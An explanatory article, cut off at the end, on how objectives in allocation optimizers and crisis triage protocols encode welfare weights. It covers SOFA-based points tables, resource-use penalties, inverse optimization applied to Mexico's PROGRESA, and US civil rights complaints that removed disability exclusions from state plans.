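# How an AI optimizer's objectives can encode whose welfare counts, and how to audit them

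## Background: objectives, rationing and welfare weights

An optimizer is a system that searches through possible choices for the one that scores highest on some measure, called its objective. When the choices concern who gets an intensive care bed, a housing place or a cash grant, the objective also fixes how much each person's welfare counts, because the help goes wherever it raises the score most. Public agencies already work this way. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) lists tutoring for students at risk of dropping out, public housing and early access to vaccines among the goods that predictive algorithms help to distribute. Auditing such a system means working out whose welfare its objective counts, and how much, and then asking whether that weighting can be defended.

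The definition above follows Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* also makes a distinction that matters to auditors, between systems that optimize and things that are only the product of optimization. A bottle cap, the paper's example, keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Triage software is often a mixture. A training algorithm searches for the model that predicts deaths with the least error, the finished model only outputs a risk for each patient, and a last step sorts the patients and selects as many as there are beds. Training and sorting each have an objective, and the two may differ. Other systems have no written objective, so an auditor can only try to infer what the paper calls the behavioral objective, which is the objective the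 system's behavior appears to serve.

### A ward with two beds

Suppose a hospital has two free intensive care beds and four patients who could use one.

| Patient | Chance of survival with a bed | Chance of survival without | Gain from the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| B | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| C | 55% | 5% | 50 points |
| D | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

The hospital wants as many people as possible to survive, so its objective is the expected number of survivors. The two beds are a constraint, a limit that every choice must satisfy. The best choice is to give the beds to B and C, which adds 1.1 survivors on average.

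Now suppose the hospital knows only the first column of percentages. It might rank patients by their chance of surviving in a bed, which is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The beds then go to A and B and add only 0.9 survivors, since A had a fair chance of surviving without one. Across the four patients, the proxy is positively correlated with the true gain (about 0.3). But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out, a positive correlation does not establish that maximizing the proxy will maximize the target, so the proxy needs testing on the choices it will guide.

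The general problem has the same shape. Choose whom to treat so that the sum of weight times predicted benefit is as large as possible, without exceeding capacity:

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_i w_i\, b_i\, x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \le K$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if person $i$ gets treatment and 0 if not, $b_i$ is the predicted benefit, and $K$ is the number of places. The welfare weight $w_i$ is how much a given benefit to person $i$ changes the objective, relative to the same benefit to someone else. The solution is to rank people by $w_i b_i$ and treat the top $K$. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) calls a version of this problem the Planner's Problem. Equal weights give the rule that economists associate with Jeremy Bentham, under which a unit of benefit counts the same whoever gets it. Putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives the rule they associate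 with John Rawls. No choice of weights is neutral, since even uniform weights reflect a judgment about how to distribute value, as *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) points out. Training a model for plain accuracy also reflects such a judgment, because it amounts to valuing a correct prediction equally for everyone.

The formula can also be used to infer welfare weights from an allocation. Giving a bed to A rather than C maximizes the weighted sum only if $30\,w_A \ge 50\,w_C$, which means that C's survival counts for at most three fifths as much as A's. This ratio is an implied exchange rate that nobody at the hospital wrote down. Hu and Chen prove that for any classifier that minimizes prediction error, there is some set of weights under which a planner would have chosen the same allocation, so the inference is always possible in principle. However,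 the inferred weights depend on how the analyst measures benefit, and although they are consistent with the allocation, they may not be what anybody intended.

### Triage and its written rules

Triage is the sorting of patients by priority when a hospital cannot treat them all. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* (Keßler and Krumpal, 2025) sets out four principles that could decide who gets the last ventilator in a disaster: maximize benefit, treat everyone equally, put the worst-off first, or reward people's value to others. These principles conflict. For example, saving the most lives favors patients with a good prognosis, which the worst-off rarely have. Keßler and Krumpal also asked 1,998 people in Europe and North America to choose between pairs of invented patients. A survival chance of 80% rather than 20% raised a patient's probability of getting the ventilator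 by 29.9 percentage points, and being 75 rather than 25 years old lowered it by 28.3. The choices alone cannot show whether the age effect came from giving the young more weight or from counting the years they stand to gain.

Crisis standards of care are official plans for rationing treatment when there is not enough for everyone. In a letter report to the US health department during the H1N1 influenza pandemic, the Institute of Medicine (2009) defined them as a "substantial change in usual healthcare operations" that a disaster makes necessary and a state government formally declares. Its committee concluded that clinicians may then give scarce treatment preferentially to the patients most likely to benefit. The committee also asked for consistency regardless of age, disability or preexisting conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the first conclusion when a preexisting condition lowers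 a patient's expected benefit.

Most state plans rely on one number, the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). Clinicians grade six organ systems from 0 to 4 and add the grades, for a total between 0 and 24. European specialists settled the score's final form in 1996 to quantify organ dysfunction, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. Many triage plans later used it to predict death in hospital.

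Health economists use a different unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), when they decide which treatments to fund. QALYs are years of life multiplied by a quality score, where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of two years at half of full health, which make one QALY.

Crisis plans are good evidence about objectives because the objectives are written down precisely enough to compute with. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, a 2024 simulation study, describes Maryland's 2021 protocol, in which patients with fewer points get higher priority. The protocol gives 1 point for a SOFA score (a measure of organ failure) of 8 or less and 4 points for a score above 14. It adds 3 points for an illness likely to kill within a year. A patient with mild organ failure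 and such an illness therefore has the same priority as a patient with severe organ failure and no such illness. New York's 2015 protocol adds nothing for the illness and would put the first patient in its highest-priority tier.

States published these rules, and Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found guidelines for 26 states by searching the web in the spring of 2020. Disability advocates, older people and civil rights groups objected to many of the plans, and the Office for Civil Rights of the US Department of Health and Human Services (OCR) took up complaints against at least five states. Ennis, Riggan and colleagues (2023), in *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity*, later found that ten states revised their procedures between November 2021 and June 2023 and two more withdrew theirs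 from public view. New York's 2015 revision of its 2007 guidelines recommended something close to an audit, which *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* describes as a periodic review of all past triage cases. However, Piscitello and colleagues found no guideline that included a discussion of its own validation or an explicit plan for state oversight, so the plans show what states told hospitals to maximize but not whom hospitals treated.

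### Five places where a weight can enter

Even if every $w_i$ in the formula is 1, a group's effective weight can change in five places: the eligibility rules, the measure of benefit, the prediction of benefit, the penalty for using the resource, and the tie-breaking rule. For example, if patient C has chronic lung disease and depends on oxygen at home, C can lose the bed at any of these five places.

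An exclusion criterion removes a person from consideration before anyone computes a score. If the rule removes patients on home oxygen, C's gain of 50 points never enters the sum, and C's weight is zero regardless of the formula. Ennis and colleagues found exclusion lists in 11 of the 32 state procedures they analyzed. In five of the 11, the listed conditions meant almost immediate death, so excluding those patients gave up very little benefit. That justification does not apply to every list. It also does not apply to Alabama's 2010 ventilator criteria. *Discrimination and Bias in State Triage Protocols Toward Populations With Intellectual Disabilities* reports that those criteria described people with severe intellectual disabilities as possible "poor candidates for ventilator support".

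Changing the unit of benefit can similarly change which patient has priority, but less visibly. Suppose A can expect 20 more years of life after recovery and C can expect 10. Giving C the bed saves 0.5 lives in expectation and giving it to A saves 0.3, so C has priority if benefit is counted in lives. If it is counted in life-years, A has priority, because A gains 6 and C gains 5. In QALYs, which critics say disadvantage older and disabled people, C's gain drops to 3 if C's quality score is 0.6, while A's stays at 6 in full health. Of the 32 procedures, 21 considered survival after hospital discharge. Their stated time horizons ranged from six months to five years, with ten years for some cancer patients in two states.

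Prediction errors are harder to check for because the written plan doesn't show them. Suppose the hospital counts lives, but its model puts C's chance of survival with a bed at 30% when it is really 55%. C's predicted gain falls from 50 percentage points to 25, and A goes ahead of C. The allocation is the same as if the hospital had given C's survival half weight. Critics of SOFA allege errors of this kind. Part of the score is the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades a patient's responses, and Ennis and colleagues report the objection that it counts against people with motor or verbal impairments. The Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* cites a 2021 study in which SOFA overestimated mortality among Black patients compared with White patients. SOFA also has the simpler problem seen in the two-bed ward, because a low score suggests that a patient will probably live but doesn't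 show how much the ventilator contributes to that chance. Specialists introduced a revised version, SOFA-2, in 2025, too late for any of these plans.

Patients also differ in how long they need a bed. If C needs one for 20 days and A for 10, a hospital that counts bed-days gains 2.5 points per day from treating C and 3 from treating A. The constraint becomes $\sum_i c_i x_i \le K$, where $c_i$ is the number of bed-days person $i$ needs and $K$ is now the number of bed-days available. There is a serious argument for counting bed-days, since 20 of them could treat two patients like A, for a joint gain of 60 points against C's 50. But doing so disadvantages anyone whose disability slows recovery, however much that person stands to gain. OCR sided with this objection. The Network for Public Health Law lists Arizona, North Carolina and Utah among the states whose revised plans dropped resource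 intensity and duration of need as criteria.

Tie-breaking rules matter more with a coarse score than with a fine-grained one, because more patients tie. New York's 2015 protocol puts every patient with a SOFA score of 7 or less in a single tier and breaks ties by lottery, so if those patients outnumber the ventilators, the lottery alone determines who gets one. Piscitello and colleagues counted six guidelines from other states that broke ties by age, in favor of the young, and five that considered first-come, first-served, which they expected to favor people with better access to health care.

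Apart from ties, these effects multiply. Let $b_i$ now stand for the true gain, in whatever unit the auditor thinks matters, and $\hat b_i$ for the gain that the system records. A system that ranks people by recorded gain per unit of charge behaves as if person $i$ had the weight

$$\frac{e_i\, w_i\, \hat b_i}{b_i\, c_i}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for eligible people and 0 for everyone else. A patient whose gain the model halves, and whose long stay doubles the charge, ends up with a quarter of the weight of an otherwise similar patient. Neither step looks drastic by itself.

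### Stated weights and hidden ones

An explicit weight $w_i$ is written in the rule, where anyone can read it. When the weighting works through a proxy, the weight isn't written in the rule, and an auditor needs data on outcomes to find it. Exclusion sets the weight to zero, and excluded people may be missing from the data because nobody scored them.

Unequal weights are not automatically wrong. Since 2022 NICE, the body that advises England's National Health Service on which treatments to fund, has multiplied QALYs by 1.2 for patients with moderately severe conditions and by 1.7 for those with the most severe. It does so openly, arguing that benefits to the severely ill deserve extra weight. According to a University of Sheffield report, the sizes of the weights and the severity cutoffs were meant to match the average weight per decision under an earlier rule for patients near the end of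 life. People can and do object to these choices. POST describes the argument that followed when NICE declined to recommend the breast cancer drug Enhertu. Three of the 26 American triage plans that Piscitello and colleagues reviewed were just as open in giving priority to health care and other key workers, to keep the response staffed. Critics replied that workers sick enough to need a ventilator would seldom recover in time to help.

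People can have arguments like these only once they can see the weights, so an audit should first reveal them. A list of who got help is not enough to do this. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) studied PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty program that was more likely to enroll indigenous households than others. They estimated how much different households gained from the program, then looked for the weights that best explained its ranking of households. Indigenous households gained so much more that the ranking implied a weight on them 11.7% lower than on other households, although the enrollment list alone would have suggested that the program favored them.

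## Writing down the objective and reading off its weights

The auditor starts by collecting every document that affects the ranking: the source code and its settings, the policy text, the points table, the cutoffs, the tie-breaking rules, and any rule for taking the resource back later. Each item needs a date, because agencies revise their rules and a decision made in March has to be compared with the rules in force in March.

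The next task is to turn the documents into a formula. Many allocation rules come down to a sum of points:

$$P_i = \beta_1 z_{i1} + \beta_2 z_{i2} + \dots$$

Each $z$ is a fact about person $i$, such as the severity of organ failure, and each $\beta$ is the number of points per unit of that fact. The ratio $\beta_2/\beta_1$ is an exchange rate, the number of units of the first fact that offset one unit of the second. Ratios are more informative than the points themselves because doubling every coefficient would change every score but leave the ranking unchanged.

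### The White and Lo points table

In March 2020, two physicians, Douglas White and Bernard Lo, published *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds* in JAMA. They argued that hospitals should not exclude whole groups of patients and should consider more than how many patients survive to discharge. They wrote that many people would favor a patient who stood to lose 40 years of life over one whose chronic illness would probably be fatal within a few years. The points table is in the article's online appendix, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (White and Lo, 2020), a model hospital policy dated March 26. The University of Pittsburgh's revision of the same title (2020) followed eight days later.

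| Points | Organ failure (both versions) | Other illness, March 26 | Other illness, April 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SOFA below 6 | | |
| 2 | SOFA 6 to 8 | Major illness with a substantial impact on long-term survival | Life expectancy under 5 years |
| 3 | SOFA 9 to 11 | | |
| 4 | SOFA 12 or more | Death likely within 1 year | Death likely within 1 year |

Every patient gets 1 to 4 points for organ failure and 0, 2 or 4 for other illness. The total runs from 1 to 8, and patients with the lowest totals have priority. Patient $i$'s total is $P_i = s_i + m_i$, where $s_i$ comes from the second column and $m_i$ from the third or fourth.

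Moving up one SOFA band adds 1 point, so in the April version an expected death within five years counted as much as two bands. A patient with a SOFA score of 4 who is expected to live four years scores 3, the same as a patient with a SOFA score of 10 who is not expected to die within five years. An auditor who had only the JAMA appendix would miss this trade-off, because the March version has no five-year criterion.

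The one-year criterion adds 4 points, while the points for organ failure, based on the SOFA score, vary by only 3. A patient with almost no organ failure who will probably die within a year therefore scores 5 and ranks behind every patient without a life-limiting illness, including those with the most severe organ failure.

Writing out the formula also lets an auditor compare it with the stated goal. Both versions list saving life-years as a goal, but the April version gives 0 points for illness both to a patient who can expect 6 more years and to one who can expect 40, so it approximates life-years poorly. The March version has a different problem in its list of example illnesses, where end-stage kidney disease adds 2 points for patients under 75 and 4 points for patients over 75. Age was supposed to matter only for breaking ties, but for these patients, passing 75 adds as many points as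 two SOFA bands.

The April revision dropped the list after its author consulted experts in disability rights and rehabilitation, who worried that clinicians would apply it as a blanket judgment. That is a good reason, but dropping the list makes auditing harder. The coefficient of 2 is still in the table, but its input is now a clinician's estimate of life expectancy, so an auditor needs a record of those estimates to know whom the 2 points affected.

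### How cutoffs and groups change the rate

The points table ranks patients, but how much a point affects their chance of getting a ventilator depends on the cutoff, which the model policy has hospitals reset at least twice a day. The policy suggests that in a severe shortage, only patients with scores of 1 to 3 might get a ventilator. Patients likely to die within a year start at 5, so none of them would get one. The policy has no exclusion criteria, but at that cutoff the effective weight on this group is zero. Patients likely to survive the year but die within five would need a SOFA score below 6 to qualify.

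Hospitals could also sort the scores into three groups (1 to 3, 4 to 5, and 6 to 8) and treat everyone in a group as tied. Age then breaks ties before the raw score does, using the bands 12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75, and over 75. Suppose a 58-year-old has a score of 3 and a 62-year-old has a score of 1. Ranking by raw score puts the 62-year-old first, but grouping puts the 58-year-old first, so a four-year age gap outweighs two bands of organ failure. White and Lo call both approaches reasonable and leave the choice to each hospital, so two hospitals with the same table could have quite different exchange rates.

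Some rules shift their weights by design as conditions worsen. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, study welfare formulas that favor the worst-off in good times and total benefit in a crisis. In their simplest case the value of an allocation is

$$\frac{\bar x}{1 + \bar x - x_{\min}}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average chance of survival and $x_{\min}$ is the lowest. Suppose a ventilator doubles anyone's chance, from 20% to 40% for frail patients and from 40% to 80% for strong ones, and there are ventilators for half of all patients. If 20% of the patients are frail, the formula favors treating them first (0.46 against 0.41). If 60% are frail, some will go without whatever happens, the minimum stays at 20%, and the formula favors the strong. An auditor who read the weights off only one of these situations would get the other one wrong, so a rule of this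 kind needs a separate reading for each level of scarcity.

### From points to lives

To convert points into welfare weights, an auditor has to know how much survival a point represents. The 2020 tables don't provide that, but a later version, the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), does. Its four bands correspond to a risk of death below 25%, 25% to 49%, 50% to 75%, and above 75%. The policy also subtracts 1 point for frontline essential workers and 1 point for people from highly disadvantaged neighborhoods.

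This calculation uses the middle of each band as the chance of survival (87.5%, 62.5%, 37.5% and 12.5%) and assumes that nobody survives without a bed. An essential worker in the second band ties with a patient in the first who isn't an essential worker, so the worker's survival counts for 87.5/62.5, or 1.4, times as much. The ratio is 1.7 between the third and second bands, and 3 between the fourth and third. The same deduction therefore favors essential workers most when they are least likely to survive. A worker in the first band would score 0, but the policy's scale starts at 1, so the deduction doesn't help that worker if a hospital rounds up.

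The 2021 version has no five-year criterion, and it explicitly gives equal priority to patients with 3 more years and 30 more years to live, to avoid disadvantaging people with life-shortening disabilities. It keeps the 4 points for expected death within a year, so the score drops sharply at twelve months. A patient with a 90% chance of surviving the hospital stay and 11 months to live scores 5, while a patient with a 20% chance and 13 months scores 4. The second patient gets the bed, even though the first is more likely to survive the stay and has more expected months of life. Measured in expected lives saved, the rule gives the first patient at most 0.2/0.9, or about 22%, of the second patient's weight.

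Data on real patients suggest that the illness points lower the priority of people who would have survived. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied White and Lo's original guideline to 40,439 past intensive care admissions in which patients had received ventilation. About 4% fell into the guideline's lowest priority group, and 56% of those survived to discharge. New York's guideline, which has no points for long-term illness, put 9% in its lowest group, and 39% of those survived.

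### An invented example: three modest factors

Large penalties are fairly easy to see in a points table because the terms are added. Multiplied terms are harder to judge by eye. Suppose a hospital's software ranks patients by predicted QALYs per bed-day. Patients E and F each have a 60% chance of survival with a bed and no chance without one, and each would live ten more years if they survived. F has a disability.

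| | Patient E | Patient F | F relative to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |
| Years of life if the patient survives | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Quality score | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Bed-days | 10 | 15 | 1/1.5 = 0.67 |
| Predicted QALYs per bed-day | 0.60 | 0.288 | 0.48 |

The implied weight on F's survival is $0.8 \times \frac{1}{1.5} \times 0.9 = 0.48$, less than half the weight on E's. A patient like E with a 29% chance of survival would get the bed ahead of F, whose true chance is 60%. A reviewer who checked the factors one at a time would see a 20% discount, five extra days in bed and a prediction 6 percentage points too low, and might well approve all three.

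The figure of 0.48 depends on a benchmark, which the auditor should state. Here the benchmark is survival, with equal years of life ahead. Someone who thinks QALYs are the right measure of benefit would leave out the quality score and get 0.60. Someone who also thinks it fair to count bed-days against a patient would get 0.90 and object only to the prediction error. They agree about how the software works but disagree about ethics. An audit that reports the factors separately lets each of them find the part they object to, and any repair has to start from the same breakdown.

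### Charging for the resource

The penalty for bed-days was the largest of the three factors and is also the hardest to judge. Suppose a hospital has 30 ventilator-days to allocate. Some patients need 5 days and others need 15, and all have a 60% chance of survival with a ventilator and none without. The hospital can treat six short-stay patients, of whom 3.6 survive on average, or two long-stay patients, of whom 1.2 survive on average. Ranking by survival per day gives a long-stay patient one third of the weight of a short-stay patient.

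Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, argue that doctors should take into account how long each patient would need a ventilator. If one patient needs it for four weeks and four others need it for one week each, the choice is between saving one person and saving four. For the same reason, they argue that a treatment that needs three staff per patient should have lower priority than one that needs a single member of staff, if the chances of survival are equal. This reasoning gives the long-stay patient's life the same weight as anyone else's, and it also counts the people who would die waiting, whom a rule that ignores duration leaves out.

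Most of the British public seems to agree. Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020), in *Which factors should be included in triage?*, asked 763 UK residents to choose one patient from each pair or toss a coin. Between 88% and 94% chose the patient who needed the shorter treatment, after reading that this would allow the hospital to treat at least one more person. But the survey varied one attribute at a time, so nobody had to decide about a patient who needed longer treatment because of a disability. When patients differed only in disability, opinion was more divided, and in three of the four comparisons about as many people tossed a coin as chose the patient with less disability or none.

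The efficiency argument also depends on a queue. Suppose the 30 ventilator-days come from two ventilators over 15 days. Each can serve three short-stay patients, one after another, but only if someone is waiting on day 6 and again on day 11. If all six arrive on the first day and can't wait, the hospital can treat two patients whichever kind it chooses. A better charge would therefore reflect what a ventilator-day could do for the next person. In the notation of the earlier formulas, the hospital would treat patient $i$ if

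$$b_i \ge \lambda c_i$$

where $\lambda$ is the benefit that one more ventilator-day would bring to someone else. With a steady supply of short-stay patients, $\lambda$ is 0.6/5, or 0.12 survivors per day, and a 15-day stay costs 1.8 survivors to save 0.6. With nobody else to treat, $\lambda$ is 0 and there should be no charge.

Dividing by bed-days penalizes long stays even when nobody else needs the bed. Suppose a hospital has two free beds and expects no new patients for two weeks. Two patients need a bed for 5 days and have a 25% chance of survival, while two others need one for 15 days and have a 60% chance. The short-stay patients rank first, with 5 percentage points of survival per bed-day against 4, so the hospital saves 0.5 people on average when it could have saved 1.2. An auditor who finds a penalty for resource use should therefore ask for evidence that other patients will need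 the beds, even if the hospital cares only about saving lives.

Disability advocates object to penalizing expected resource use at all. The Center for Public Representation's *Updated evaluation framework*, written for judging triage plans, rejects decisions based on a perception that someone's disability will require more resources, and asks for plans to prohibit them explicitly. The objection is partly about evidence. The Hastings Center's *When It Comes to Rationing Disability Rights Law Prohibits More than Prejudice* points out that it is difficult to predict how long someone will need a ventilator, and concludes that anticipated duration should not determine who gets one. Assumptions about particular groups can also be wrong. *Frailty Triage*, a review of the ethics of rationing by frailty, cites a meta-analysis that found no significantly longer intensive care stays among frail older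 patients, perhaps because more of them died. A model that learns from past stays would treat patients who die early as needing few resources.

Better data would answer those points, but even a perfectly accurate charge gives F a lower priority because of the disability. OCR accepted this objection of principle when states dropped their resource-use criteria. *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic* (2020), an essay in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, argues, however, that the law permits hospitals to consider how much of a scarce treatment a patient will probably use, if the estimate is based on medical evidence and not a stereotype.

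I think the efficiency argument is strong when there is a real queue and the predicted stays are accurate, and weak otherwise. Even when it is strong, it doesn't settle who should bear the burden. An auditor can at least report how many extra survivors the charge produces, alongside the weight the objective then gives disabled patients.

A policy can also penalize long treatment outside its score, where an auditor who reads only the points table would miss it. The White and Lo policy assigns no points for length of stay, but it gives each patient a ventilator for a trial period, after which a triage team reviews their progress. If the trial lasts 10 days and a patient's disability means that improvement usually shows after 14, the review can have the same effect as a penalty in the score. The April 2020 revision added a warning that patients with certain disabilities may need longer trials.

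### Working backward from decisions

Sometimes an auditor has no formula to read, because a vendor keeps it secret or because officials decided case by case. The auditor can then use inverse optimization, which searches for the weights that would make past decisions optimal. This approach also suits language models.

Each decision limits the weights, as the choice between A and C did in the two-bed ward, and several decisions together can set both a lower and an upper limit on a weight. If a hospital chose a disabled patient who stood to gain 50 percentage points of survival over a nondisabled patient who stood to gain 20, its weight on disabled patients was at least 0.4 of its weight on others. If it also passed over a disabled patient who stood to gain 50 points for a nondisabled patient who stood to gain 30, the relative weight was at most 0.6. More decisions narrow the range until two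 of them conflict. The auditor then has to allow for mistakes and look for the weights that make the whole record most probable.

Björkegren and colleagues did this for PROGRESA, the Mexican cash program described above. They modeled the value of enrolling household $i$ as

$$\Delta S_i = \mu_i \Big(\Delta v_{i0} + \sum_{j>0} \lambda_j\, \Delta v_{ij} + C\Big)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the household's welfare weight, $\Delta v_{i0}$ is its gain in consumption, and the other $\Delta v_{ij}$ are its gains in child health and school attendance. Each $\lambda_j$ is the value of one of those gains relative to consumption (here $\lambda$ has nothing to do with ventilator-days), and $C$ is the value of enrolling a household regardless of any measured effect.

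To estimate the gains, they used the government's random choice of which villages joined in 1998 (320 of 506) and which waited until 2000. They used a machine learning method called a causal forest to estimate how the effects differed among 6,642 households with children, then fitted $\mu$, $\lambda$ and $C$ to the program's poverty-score ranking.

Indigenous households ranked 47% higher than otherwise similar households. The implied weight on them was 11.7% lower in the main estimate, but given the standard error, it could be anywhere from about 4% to 19% lower. The same method can compare two versions of a rule. When the team applied it to the poverty score that Mexico adopted in 2003, the implied weight on indigenous households was close to that on other households. The estimates for health and schooling were too imprecise to show much about how the program valued either.

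The main limit of inverse optimization is that it can recover only the product of weight and believed benefit from past choices. Halving someone's believed benefit has the same effect as halving their weight, as with the prediction error that left patient C without a bed. An auditor therefore cannot tell from any number of past decisions whether a triage officer gives disabled patients' lives half weight or wrongly believes that treatment helps them half as much. The remedies differ, because better information would correct the mistaken belief but probably not change the low weight. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that policymakers who held mistaken beliefs could use the results to correct the policy. To separate the two explanations, an auditor needs evidence of what the decision-makers believed at the time, such as saved model predictions or written estimates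 of prognosis.

Missing variables cause a similar confusion. If officials discriminate by race and the analyst leaves race out, the results may show a preference based on income instead. Leaving an outcome out of the model also sets its value to zero. The paper therefore recommends including characteristics that might be a source of bias as well as those the policy is meant to favor.

The method also needs good estimates of benefit for people who were turned down, which PROGRESA's random rollout provided. Hospitals do not assign ventilators at random and have little data on how patients fare without one. An auditor of a triage system would usually have to assume a range of benefits and report the implied weight for each. If the weight on disabled patients stays well below 1 across every plausible assumption, the auditor can be fairly confident that the system counts their welfare for less.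 If it is below 1 under some plausible assumptions and above 1 under others, past decisions alone cannot show whether the system favors or disfavors them.

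## Finding people excluded before anyone is scored

Working backward from decisions reveals nothing about people who were never considered. An exclusion criterion sets their weight to zero, and a blank field or an incomplete database can do the same even when no rule excludes them. An auditor therefore has to examine what happens before scoring starts. Exclusions in American triage plans are unusually well documented because disability groups challenged specific provisions and OCR published the replacements.

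### Alabama's 2010 criteria

Under the flowchart in the State of Alabama's *Criteria for Mechanical Ventilator Triage Following Proclamation of Mass-Casualty Respiratory Emergency* (2010), hospitals would first check every patient with a respiratory illness against a list of exclusion criteria. Patients who met any of them would get supportive or palliative care, and only the others would get a SOFA score. The criteria included dementia, metastatic cancer, severe burns and lung disease that required continuous oxygen at home, so patient C from the two-bed ward would never have received a score. A hospital that ran out of ventilators could also take them away from patients who met these criteria.

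The passage on intellectual disability was more hedged than the rest. It described people with severe or profound "mental retardation" as "unlikely candidates for ventilator support", but noted that people with intellectual disabilities now live into their sixties on average. It recommended basing decisions on earlier function and expected recovery "rather than by diagnosis". However, this all appeared under an instruction not to offer ventilators to patients with end-stage organ failure. When the Center for Public Representation (2020) announced a complaint against the state, it combined the two parts and said hospitals were ordered to "not offer mechanical ventilator support" to people with these disabilities.

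That reading leaves out the qualifications, but a hurried triage officer, or a programmer who needed a yes or a no, could easily have done the same. The caveat about diagnosis would have given little protection, because the criteria defined a patient's earlier function to include social, intellectual and professional life. That definition counts against someone with a lifelong intellectual disability regardless of their chance of survival.

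Age was a weaker case because the criteria contained no age cutoff. In the last of three tiers, however, each hospital could restrict treatment using survival data for groups of patients, and these restrictions "may include age-based criteria". The summary list excluded anyone on dialysis, but the detailed criteria mentioned dialysis only for acute kidney failure related to the current illness. An auditor who finds two versions of a filter should count the people each one would remove.

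### The complaints and what replaced the rules

The Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc of the United States filed their complaint with OCR on March 24, 2020. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*, advocates had filed a similar complaint against Washington State the day before. OCR responded on March 28 with a bulletin, HHS's *Civil Rights, HIPAA, and the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020). In it, OCR told health care providers not to deny care because of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life or judgments about a disabled person's relative "worth", and to assess each patient individually on the best available objective medical evidence.

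Alabama settled on April 8. The state had already released new guidelines in February, but HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) explains that the 2010 criteria were still on some state web pages and that it was unclear whether hospitals could still apply them. Alabama agreed to remove the links, to announce that the criteria were not in effect, and to avoid both categorical age cutoffs and provisions that single out certain disabilities. But the Center for Public Representation pointed out that the new guidelines did not address how hospitals would ration ventilators. Hospitals would have had to work out their own rules, possibly with exclusions that would not appear in any state document.

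Pennsylvania's guidelines listed impairments that lowered a patient's priority. Advocates complained on April 3 that the state was using "preexisting conditions that are disabilities" to set priority scores without assessing patients individually. By April 16 the state had removed the automatic penalties and required individual assessments, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020). Such a penalty excludes patients when the cutoff is strict enough, as the White and Lo points table showed, even though it is not formally an exclusion.

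The Tennessee resolution of June 26 went much further. The complaint alleged that the state's plan would disqualify people with advanced neuromuscular disease, metastatic cancer, traumatic brain injury or dementia. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) lists five changes.

| Issue | Earlier plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Some diagnoses excluded a patient | Clinicians assess each patient individually |
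| Long-term survival | Life expectancy could affect priority | Only the risk of imminent death counts |
| Resource use | No clear rule against counting it | Needing more or longer care because of age or disability does not lower priority |
| Survival score | No provision for adjusting it | Clinicians adjust it when a disability would make it inaccurate |
| A patient's own ventilator | No explicit protection | Hospitals do not reassign it to someone else |

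The score was SOFA, which includes a coma scale that can count a long-standing speech or movement impairment as acute illness. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund's *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020) describes the resolution as the first time OCR had addressed resource use, adjustments to a score or personal ventilators, and Tennessee as the first state to explicitly drop longer-term survival as a criterion.

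The Utah complaint, resolved on August 20, also covered people with cystic fibrosis and people who need help with daily living. According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020), the state made all five of Tennessee's changes and told hospitals to remove the life expectancy and resource use criteria from their own plans. Utah also barred hospitals from pressing patients to give up life-sustaining treatment and from imposing blanket do-not-resuscitate policies to save resources.

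In January 2021 OCR announced similar work with North Carolina, two regional bodies in Texas and the Indian Health Service (American Hospital Association, 2021). Arizona followed on May 25, after technical assistance from OCR. Advocates had complained that the state's protocols allowed clinicians to wrongly judge that some disabled people had a shorter life expectancy. The revised standards allow decisions based only on short-term survival. Hospitals must also make reasonable modifications to their version of SOFA, according to the Bazelon Center (2021). The state's health director said that some hospitals had come close to using the crisis standards in the summer of 2020 but none had, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Arizona revises crisis standards of care after federal complaint*. The Arizona case is therefore evidence about written rules, not about how hospitals treated patients.

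These were all negotiated outcomes, not court rulings. In the Utah announcement, HHS describes a voluntary process in which OCR mediates without determining legal liability, and it closed the Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah complaints without finding liability. These outcomes are good evidence of what OCR objected to and what states were willing to change, but they do not establish that the old provisions were illegal.

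Under the new rules, ranking by short-term survival still gives lower priority to patients whose disability actually makes them more likely to die in hospital. When individual assessments replace an exclusion list, an auditor can no longer find exclusions by reading the plan, so the hospital has to record each assessment, including any adjustment to the score and the reason for it.

### Exclusion by omission at Stanford

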